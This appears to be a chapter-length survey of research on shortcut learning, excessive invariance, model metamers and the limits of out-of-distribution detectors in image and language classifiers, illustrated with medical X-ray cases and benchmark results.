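A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is plainly visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain.

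| | All pneumothoraces | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pneumothoraces in the test set | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| AUROC for recognising pneumothorax | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. They do not report that any hospital used this network. If a hospital had used it to find new cases, nearly all of those patients would have come from the group on which it did worst, and the overall figure of 0.87 would have overstated its performance on them.

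*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax models predicted a consistently higher probability of disease when a drain was visible, in two datasets, in both sexes, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. An untreated patient has no drain, which lowers the predicted probability. If it falls far enough, the result looks like a confident "no pneumothorax", and a rule that refers doubtful cases to a doctor will not refer this one.

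The exact AUROC values should be treated with some caution because the collection's labels come from written radiology reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions that some images taken after treatment are still labelled positive. The network may have been marked correct on those images for recognising a drain when there was little else to recognise.

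In the other case, several groups published networks early in the COVID-19 pandemic that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The images of uninfected patients came from one American hospital, and the 408 images of infected patients came mostly from figures in scientific papers. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

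One such difference was the marker that distinguishes the left and right sides of the body. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one infected patient's X-ray and one uninfected patient's. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient (a change in log odds of −5.63) and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one (+13.85). Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. This test used only one pair of images, but other tests gave similar results. For example, moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in infected patients' images, also raised the odds.

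The network could wrongly clear infected patients at a hospital whose X-rays resemble the uninfected collection. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, warned that such shortcuts could lead to diagnostic errors if clinics used the models. Testing at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well at new hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could keep working there and make a network look better than it is.

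Detectors may not help much with such cases. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), distance-based detectors find gross outliers well but do poorly on subtle differences in how a hospital takes its images. These differences can worsen a model's performance without triggering the detector.

### Backgrounds without birds

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) directly tests whether shortcuts weaken detectors. Ming and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. They set the share of training birds that appeared on the matching background at 50%, 70% and 90%. At 50%, the background gives no information about the type of bird.

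They then gave the networks two kinds of foreign image. The first kind, which they call spurious OOD, showed land or water with no bird, so a person would say that neither label fits. The second kind consisted of house numbers and two collections of assorted scenes, with neither a bird nor a familiar background. The detector used the energy score, and the table gives FPR@95, the share of foreign images that it accepted as normal.

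| Birds on the matching background | Landscapes without birds | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

A stronger correlation made detection worse for both kinds. The increase for landscapes was about 15 points, though, and the standard deviation across only four runs was about 12 points. The detector also accepted 60% of the empty landscapes when the background had no predictive value, so the shortcut explains only part of the problem. The networks' answers are clearer evidence that they relied on the shortcut, since they labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird".

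Ming and colleagues found the same with faces. They trained a network to recognise grey hair using photographs in which most grey-haired people were men. When they tested it on photographs of bald men, it labelled 86.5% of them "grey hair".

They also compared five detectors. Maximum probability, energy and ODIN (a refinement of maximum probability) use the network's outputs. Mahalanobis distance and a score based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly features occur together, use its features. For birds, they used the networks trained with 70% matching backgrounds.

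| Score | Landscapes without birds accepted | Unrelated images accepted (bird network) | Bald men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% |
| ODIN | 77.3% | 34.1% | 81.1% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% |
| Gram matrices | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% |

The two feature-based scores rejected nearly all unrelated images but accepted most of the landscapes and bald men. A developer who tested a detector only on house numbers would conclude that it was almost perfect. The two scores did much better in a third test with coloured digits, where the Gram score accepted only 4.3% of the foreign images that shared the familiar colours. How badly a shortcut affects a detector therefore depends on the data.

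A theorem in the paper explains why confidence fails. It splits the representation into invariant features, which belong to the bird, and environmental features, which belong to the background, and considers a classifier that uses both. If the two classes are equally common and an input has no feature that bears on the kind of bird, the probability of "waterbird" is

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βb))

Here b measures how strongly the background points to water, and β is a positive constant that fixes how much the classifier relies on it. Solving for b gives

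b = log(c / (1 − c)) / (2β)

This has a solution for every c between 0 and 1, so for any level of confidence, there is a background that produces it without a bird. If β is 1, a background with b = 2.3 gives 99% confidence.

This can happen even when a model is trained on several environments to find a rule that holds in all of them. Ming and colleagues show that if there are no more environments than background features, and the environments' average backgrounds differ enough, the best classifier gives at least one combination of background features the same weight in every environment. Training can therefore settle on a rule that uses the background. The theorem does not establish how common such inputs are. It also concerns only the classifier's output, so a score based on the representation could still respond to the missing bird.

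In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) try to build such a score. They start with a prototype for each class, which is the average representation of its training examples. An input's score is its distance to the nearest prototype. Most waterbirds in the training data are on water, so the waterbird prototype is close to water scenes in general, and an empty lake gets a fairly normal score.

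Their method, SPROD, therefore classifies the training examples by nearest prototype and identifies the mistakes. Waterbirds misclassified as landbirds are probably the ones on land, so they get their own prototype. SPROD then assigns every waterbird to the nearer of the two waterbird prototypes and averages each group again, so that each prototype mixes the two backgrounds less than before. This requires no background labels or foreign images. Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other detectors on five datasets with shortcuts. On average, it improved AUROC by 4.7% and FPR@95 by 9.3% over the second-best method.

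SPROD depends on exceptions in the training data. If every cat is black, every dog is white, and the first prototypes classify them all correctly, SPROD has no mistakes to learn from and keeps one prototype per class.

### Features that are missing and features that are unused

A network that classifies birds by their background may have lost the information about the bird itself, or it may still represent the bird but give it too little weight. A better uncertainty score can help only if the network still represents the bird.

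Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to tell whether a network failed to learn a feature or learned it but relies on a shortcut instead. They train the network as usual, then replace its last layer with one fitted to a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. The rest of the network stays the same, so any improvement must come from features it already had.

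On Waterbirds, the new last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. The worst group is the combination of label and shortcut on which the network does worst, such as waterbirds on land. On a set of celebrity photographs in which few men have blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method also helped on two text datasets. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both image sets, because the shortcut had been useful for most examples.

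In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the background rule. It got 38.4% of the worst group right. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got 94% right, so it had learned to recognise the birds even though it usually followed the background when the two conflicted. Its earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many birds, probably helped.

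Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the vehicles completely, looked at the networks' outputs. A representation can contain a feature that the outputs don't reflect, so their results don't necessarily conflict with the ones above. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with stacked pictures and looked at the features. When the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could recognise it well, even though the original network got every image in the worst group wrong. When the lower half showed a car or truck, a new last layer could not recognise it well if every training image followed the pattern, but could if 1% of them broke it.

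A feature thus seems to disappear from the representation only when the shortcut is perfect and much simpler than the feature. The colour classifier may be such a case. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions to the shortcut, so a feature that fails to affect the score is probably more often present in the representation than missing from it. This is still not easy to fix, because whoever fits the new last layer needs examples that break the shortcut and has to know what the shortcut is to find them.

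Last-layer retraining also has limits. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network and raised the share of such images it classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. When a whole network was trained on images with altered textures, the share was 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts.

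### Large pretrained models

Developers now usually start from a large model that has already trained on varied data. D'Amour and colleagues found that this does not remove underspecification, even though varied data might be expected to contain more exceptions to any one shortcut. They fine-tuned 30 copies of an image network that had first trained on a far larger collection than ImageNet. The copies' accuracy averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on photographs with very low contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

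They did a similar test with BERT, an early language model. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the standard test. They then had the models compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". In some models, the judgements followed the actual share of women in each profession closely (a correlation of 0.7), and in others only loosely (0.3).

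Models that answer questions about images are not trained to predict one fixed set of labels, so it is less obvious that they would learn shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that they do, because objects and their usual surroundings still occur together in the training data. It also examines whether a model trained to ignore some shortcuts can learn to ignore shortcuts in general.

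*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* tested general and medical vision-language models on chest X-rays. The models were accurate on average, but their accuracy collapsed on particular diagnoses. The paper repeated its main test on a collection of X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, so label errors could not easily explain the result.

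## Inputs that people tell apart and networks do not

A network can go wrong in two opposite ways when an input changes. It is too sensitive if its answer changes although people notice no relevant difference, as with the adversarial examples mentioned earlier. It is too invariant if its activations stay the same although people would change their answer. Some invariance is useful, since an animal classifier should ignore lighting, but the colour classifier has too much because it also ignores shape. In ordinary use, this fault appears only when someone photographs a white cat. Researchers can search for such faults directly by computing pictures that a given network cannot distinguish.

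Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define both errors by comparing the network with an oracle, which stands for the label that people would give. Let D(x) be the network's answer, o(x) the oracle's label, and G(x) the network's activations at some stage. An altered input x* is a perturbation-based adversarial example of x if

D(x*) ≠ D(x), although o(x*) = o(x)

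and an invariance-based adversarial example of x if

G(x*) = G(x), although o(x*) ≠ o(x)

Comparing the picture of the white cat with one of a black cat shows that the classifier is too sensitive to colour. Comparing the same picture with one of a white dog shows that the classifier is also too invariant to shape, which explains why a detector raises no alarm.

Whether a detector can still separate the two inputs depends on which stage G stands for. If only the final answer is the same, the confidence may differ. If the logits or the activations of a whole layer are the same, no score computed from that stage onwards can separate the inputs, as shown earlier.

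### Different pictures with the same logits

Most networks discard information at every layer, which makes it hard to find all the pictures that could have produced a given output. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network. Its output contains as many numbers as the picture, and running the network in reverse recovers the picture exactly.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the network outputs just as many. Of these outputs, 1,000 (z_s) serve as logits for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classifier does not use the other 149,528 (z_n). The network misclassified 29.5% of the test photographs, an error rate between those of two standard networks, VGG-19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

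The attack, which the paper calls metameric sampling, takes the logits of picture A and the unused numbers of picture B, joins them, and runs the network in reverse:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B))

The new picture looks like B but has exactly the same logits as A. If the network gives A a 99% probability of being a goldfinch, it gives the new picture the same probability, whatever B shows. Jacobsen and colleagues produced pictures with different contents for which the network gave identical probabilities over all 1,000 classes.

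Some of the pictures have coloured blotches, because there may be no real photograph with that combination of z_s and z_n. The fault also occurs in networks that aren't invertible. The team adjusted the pixels of one image over 3,000 steps until its logits in an ordinary ResNet-152 nearly matched those of another image. The content of the two images could again differ completely.

More data does not necessarily help. In a toy problem from the paper, the task is to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on, in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. Suppose a classifier computes a point's length from all but the last coordinate. That coordinate usually contributes about a hundredth of the squared length, so the computed lengths are about 0.995 and 9.95, and a threshold of 5.5 classifies almost every ordinary point correctly. But raising the last coordinate of an inner point to about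 9.95 puts it on the outer sphere without changing the computed length. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in a trained network that had classified every test point correctly.

### Why cross-entropy permits this

In an invertible network trained on handwritten digits, the numbers that the network's output did not use held enough information to identify the digit about as accurately as the logits did. The logits gave the wrong digit for 0.39% of test images, and a separate classifier trained only on the unused numbers was wrong for 0.34%.

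Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since an invertible network loses nothing, the information that a picture x holds about its label y splits into two terms:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

With ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Training with cross-entropy pushes the first term towards 3.3. The second term measures only the information about the label that z_n adds beyond what z_s provides, so it falls to nearly zero as the first term approaches 3.3, whether z_n contains no information about the digit or a complete copy of it. The loss is the same in both cases. If z_n does contain a copy, replacing z_n with that of a different digit changes the visible digit but not the logits.

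Jacobsen and colleagues therefore propose a different loss, independence cross-entropy. A second classifier learns to predict the label from z_n, while the network learns to classify correctly from the logits, z_s, and to make the second classifier fail. This pushes information about the label out of z_n and into the logits. After training, exchanging z_n between images changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The logits' error rate was 0.38%, as good as before, while the second classifier's rose to 27.7%. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so z_n still contained a fair amount of information about the digit.

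They also tested the loss on shortcuts. In one set of training digits, a single pixel on the left border identified the class, and the test digits lacked it. In another, each class had its own background texture, and the test digits had random textures.

| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
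| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The new loss helped, but the best network still misclassified a third of the digits when one pixel was removed. A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the logits keep all the information about the label that the shifted images contain. One condition is that z_n contains no information about the label in training. The 27.7% suggests that the network did not meet this condition on plain digits. Even if the conditions hold, the logits may contain the information in a form that the final decision step does not use correctly. The loss also requires an invertible network, because a second classifier can have access to everything the logits leave out only in such a network.

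### Training against small changes

Engineers often train networks to keep their answers when someone changes a picture slightly. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust in this sense. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that this training can make networks more likely to miss changes that alter what the picture shows. One of their examples is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most small changes in brightness then have no effect, so the classifier is very robust. But faint strokes with a brightness of 0.49 could turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, and the classifier would erase them before choosing a digit.

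The general problem is that engineers define "slightly" by choosing a distance ε, then train the network to keep its answer for every change smaller than that. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would make people label a particular picture differently. If ε is larger than ε*, a network that meets the requirement must get some pictures wrong. If ε is smaller, the network may still be too sensitive to harmless changes larger than ε, such as the stronger lamp in the earlier example, which changed the photograph more than a change of ears did.

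A distance measure would solve this if it always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify each picture by its nearest labelled example.

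The researchers tested the trade-off on handwritten digits, the only image task on which networks had become strongly robust in this sense. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to look more like it. People then labelled the altered digits, and an alteration counted as a success if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded for 37% of the digits and alterations made by hand for 88%.

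For 87% of the test digits, one of the networks answered correctly and had a mathematical certificate that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. This network agreed with people on 60% of the program's images and on only 12% of the handmade ones, about the rate expected from guessing. The certificate was still correct, because the network kept its answers while people changed theirs.

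The evidence from 2019 was less consistent. When changing only a few pixels made people read a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 54% of the time and a network built to withstand such changes agreed 38% of the time, but another robust design reached 58%. When every pixel could change a little, the ordinary network never agreed with people, so robustness could not lower the agreement further. Tramèr and colleagues later found that more robust networks disagreed with people more often, and that even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 per pixel did worse than undefended ones. A certificate of this kind covers only the network's answer, so its confidence may still change and a detector might flag some of these images.

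### Model metamers

In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same. Two mixtures of wavelengths can look like the same yellow, for example, because the eye has only three kinds of colour sensor. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to networks. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network as a natural picture or sound does.

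To make one, the researchers record the activations a that a photograph produces at that stage. They start from random noise, compute its activations a′, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to reduce

‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

while the network's weights stay fixed. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched far better than those of two random photographs and the network gave it the same label as the original. All later stages then nearly match too, but earlier ones generally do not.

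People saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair", so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. People recognised metamers from later stages less often, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last stages of all ten standard networks that Feather and colleagues tested. Most of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's mistakes showed no consistent pattern. The networks recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. Speech networks gave the same result when people picked the spoken word from 793 options. An earlier study, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, agrees with the speech result.

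Feather and colleagues then varied the training and the design to find out what would make late metamers recognisable.

| Change to the image network | People's recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Training on much larger collections | Still fell steeply at late stages |
| Training without labels | Approached chance at the final stages |
| Training on pictures with altered textures | No better than with ordinary training |
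| Training with random perturbations | No benefit like that of adversarial training |
| Training with adversarial perturbations | Better in every version, but incomplete at late stages |
| Smoothing signals before each loss of resolution | Much better at middle stages, little better at the end |

Training on images with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape, which corrects a known shortcut but leaves most of the unwanted invariance in place. Performance on unusual pictures such as line drawings and silhouettes also did not predict how recognisable a network's metamers were (the correlations were about −0.16 and not significant). A network can therefore do well on a standard test of distribution shift and still have metamers that people cannot recognise.

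Adversarial training helped here, whereas Tramèr and colleagues found that it did harm, probably because the changes differed in size. A change of 0.4 per pixel is enough to turn one digit into another. On photographs, Tramèr and colleagues needed a change of size 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while Feather and colleagues measured robustness at size 3, well inside the range where the label stays the same. However, more robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not significant.

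Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Much of the excess invariance is therefore specific to one network. This helps detectors that compare several networks, because when one network cannot tell a picture from a dog, the others may well be able to. It doesn't help with the white cat, because the networks are likely to share the colour rule.

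### Whether such pictures matter in use

No camera takes pictures that look like late metamers, which is some reason to doubt that they have any bearing on deployed systems. A ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features, so from any photograph there are at least 148,480 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels leaves the features the same, to a first approximation. Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of the images that lie in those directions, and nothing makes a search that starts from noise end at one. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, a study of human vision, warns that synthesised metamers are a small subset of all that exist and that the method of making them can strongly affect the result. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample metamers evenly.

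A metamer still proves that no threshold on a score computed from the matched layer can reject it without also rejecting the original picture. Developers install detectors to catch unforeseen inputs, so it is useful to know beforehand what a detector would miss. But metamers don't show how often networks fail to distinguish natural inputs that people can tell apart. Evidence from shortcuts, such as Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures, which were made of ordinary images, is more informative about that.

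A detector that used activations from early stages could reject noise-like metamers, because their activations there differ from the original's. White cats would be harder to catch this way, because a white cat resembles ordinary training pictures at early stages too, apart from the details that make it a cat.

People may also have blind spots, in which case the mismatch would be a general property of recognition rather than a fault of networks. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), participants judged some generated scenes to be the same as the originals. Feather and colleagues reply that nobody can yet compute a person's metamers the way they can compute a network's. They add that much of the networks' excess invariance is avoidable, as shown by the changes that helped in their tests.

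### Metamers that stay recognisable

If excess invariance is mostly particular to one network, a picture that produces the same activations as the original in several networks should look more like the original. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by adjusting each picture for a few steps on one network at a time, in rotation. With four convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbouring patches, the pictures stayed recognisable even when they matched a layer 80% of the way through each network. Across all the groups of networks in the study, other networks recognised an average of 42% of the late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

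Vision transformers, which relate all parts of a picture to each other from the first layer, behaved differently. Groups of ordinary transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking metamers, but other networks often misclassified them, so a metamer that looks natural may not preserve the original content. Lukas and colleagues assessed recognition with other networks and image-quality measures rather than by asking people to name the pictures, so the comparison with human vision is indirect.

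*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) examined how far such invariances extend across network designs. The researchers used 80 image networks from 15 families to predict people's brain responses to photographs, and made 9,000 metamers that kept the predictions of one family nearly constant. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between predictions for two unrelated photographs, the metamers changed predictions by 0.09 within their own family and by 0.41 in other families. Members of an ensemble drawn from several families should therefore share fewer blind spots than members drawn from a single family. The study measured predicted responses in two visual areas of the brain, not labels, so it doesn't show how many errors such an ensemble would catch.

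Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for invariances by keeping one output, such as the logit for "cup", close to its original value while changing the pixels or an earlier layer's activations as much as possible. Changing the pixels mostly altered the picture's brightness and contrast. Changing a middle layer mostly altered texture, and changing a deep layer altered the pose or number of objects.

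Twenty-five people sorted the pictures into 12 categories. Pictures from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were easier to recognise than those from a standard one at every stage. This advantage shrank as the changed layer got deeper, because recognition fell for the adversarially trained network and rose for the standard one. Adversarial training seems to have brought what the network ignores closer to what people ignore, but more for pixels than for objects. The result depends on the kind of robustness. When training limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, the pictures stayed recognisable to other networks at every depth.

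These pictures are not strict metamers, because only one output had to stay close, and in one test it fell by 34% on average. A detector that used the other logits or the features might therefore flag them. The method also makes its pictures with a generator trained on natural images, so they all look more natural than pictures that start from noise. This probably explains part of the difference from the results of Feather and colleagues.

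These methods all start with changes a network ignores and then test whether people ignore them too. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with what people notice. Eight participants saw a photograph and an altered version for a fifth of a second each, to the side of where they were looking, and then had to match a third image to one of the two. A program adjusted the size of the alteration until they were right about 71% of the time. The alterations were based on features from an early, middle or late layer of an adversarially trained network. Those based on the early layer had to be larger for people to notice them.

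The mismatch was therefore greatest at the start of the network. Feather and colleagues found it greatest at the end, but they measured the opposite error, in which the network ignores differences that people notice. Early layers register differences that people overlook, at least in brief glimpses away from the centre of vision. This is another reason to expect false alarms from a detector that uses early layers.

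## How often standard detectors miss new kinds of input

People encounter metamers only in laboratories. To measure how often detectors miss inputs that a camera could produce, researchers show a trained classifier photographs of things that belong to none of its classes and count how many the detector accepts. Each photograph is a shift that matters to people, because any class the classifier chooses is wrong.

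Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training task did not require the network to retain the differences between cats and dogs. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

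### How much of the error a better score could remove

A network that knows only three classes is an extreme case. Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their foreign images came from three collections: ImageNet-OOD (new kinds of object), Textures (close-ups of patterns and surfaces) and iNaturalist (nature photographs). For each network and collection, they computed three AUROCs:

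- A_all is the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on all the features.
- A_best is its AUROC on selected features. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the features of normal and foreign images vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the best detection.
- A_oracle is the AUROC, on new images, of the linear classifier described earlier. They call it an oracle because it trains on both normal and foreign images.

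The differences between these AUROCs split the detector's error by cause. The last column uses made-up AUROCs of 0.75, 0.87 and 0.93.

| Part of the error | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and foreign features cannot be told apart | 1 − A_oracle | 0.07 |
| Irrelevant features swamp the distance | A_best − A_all | 0.12 |
| Other faults of the score | A_oracle − A_best | 0.06 |
| Total | 1 − A_all | 0.25 |

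For the two vision transformers in the test, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the error that the oracle avoided. Their representations contained the information needed to detect new kinds of input, but the distance measure obscured it. Two refinements of the distance, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to discount irrelevant variation using ordinary data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved the transformers' detection little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

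Larger models reduce the error slowly. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve models, up to the largest version of DINOv2, an image model trained on a huge collection of unlabeled internet pictures. Even on that model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, meaning it misranked more than one pair in twenty. They call this error irreducible, though the true minimum may be lower because a linear oracle can miss differences that another score would find. The best ordinary score did worse than the oracle on every model, so better scores could still reduce the error.

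### Confident answers to new classes

Scores based on the logits also miss many foreign images. Li and colleagues tested four of them (maximum probability, maximum logit, entropy and energy) on 14 ImageNet models and the same three foreign collections. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, each score accepted more than 60% of the foreign ones on average, and maximum probability accepted 66.5%. On ImageNet-OOD, the small network ResNet-18 accepted 83% to 86% of images, depending on the score, and the largest DINOv2 model still accepted 45% to 56%.

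Some new inputs lie far from any boundary between classes. Pictures of striped patterns, for instance, got about the same confidence as ordinary ImageNet photographs, so all the logit scores performed close to chance on them. Detectors can also mistake normal images for new ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a network may reasonably split its confidence between two correct labels. When Li and colleagues used these photographs alone as the normal images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6.

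Adding feature scores to logit scores helped several models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in language. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. They then tested it on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. According to the paper's text, the share of these new examples accepted as familiar was above 0.95 for SNLI and above 0.92 for QNLI, but its table gives 0.826 to 0.884 for QNLI.

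SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so the model may answer many SNLI examples correctly, and failing to flag a correct answer does no harm. Missed detections matter more on QNLI, which is a different task.

### Why more data can make detection worse

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty shrinks everywhere as the training set grows. Their experiment used a Bayesian method, which keeps a distribution over plausible weights (the posterior) instead of a single best set.

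In one experiment, researchers took the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They then used the Laplace approximation, which describes the plausible weights with a normal distribution centred on the best ones. The distribution is narrower when the training loss rises more sharply as the weights move away from their best values. Each further example makes the loss rise more sharply, so the distribution narrows and the variance of a logit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n examples.

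The effect on confidence is easy to calculate for two classes. If a logit has mean m and variance v over the plausible weights, the average probability is approximately

p ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−k)), with k = m / √(1 + πv/8)

Suppose a familiar input and an unfamiliar one both have m = 4, but v is 40 times larger for the unfamiliar one because the training data contain little information about it.

| Training examples | v, familiar | v, foreign | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, foreign |
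|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40 | 0.967 | 0.727 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.981 | 0.924 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.982 | 0.976 |

A threshold could easily separate the two inputs with 100 examples, but with 10,000 the gap is 0.006, and the ordinary variation between familiar inputs would hide it. Detection in the experiment also got worse with more data, until it approached that of a single network with the best weights.

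Every plausible last layer received the same features, so the experiment could not include the kind of disagreement discussed earlier, between a network that uses colour and one that uses shape.

Disagreement between networks is also hard to isolate in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested twelve methods, including ensembles, that average over many plausible predictions. They split each method's total uncertainty into disagreement and a remainder, which should reflect ambiguity in the image. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method. They estimate that the data account for a correlation of at most 0.45, so disagreement, which is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, mostly duplicates the remainder.

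### What detectors respond to

If a test's photographs of new classes come from another source, they may differ from the familiar ones in lighting, framing or resolution, and a detector may do well by responding to those differences instead of to the new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) aims to remove these differences. It takes its new classes from ImageNet-21K, a much larger set that includes the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes and whose photographs were all gathered by the same process. The new photographs therefore look much like the familiar ones in style.

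The difficulty was making sure that the new classes were really new. Yang and colleagues removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They removed all living things, because categories such as "herbivore" overlap with known animals in ways that the class hierarchy doesn't record. They also dropped classes that people can't tell apart in a photograph, such as violas and violins. Selecting classes by hand took 20 hours, and a final check of the images took six. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

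An example from Yang and colleagues raises the same problem as the white cat. For a network trained on only dogs and vehicles, a cat is a new class if the network has learned "dog", but a network that has learned to separate animals from vehicles would treat the cat as another animal. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases where they could, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out some of the shifts that matter here.

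They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the AUROC for detecting new objects in two comparisons. In the right-hand column, the normal images are sketches of familiar objects, so a detector that responded only to the kind of object shown would still score well above 0.5.

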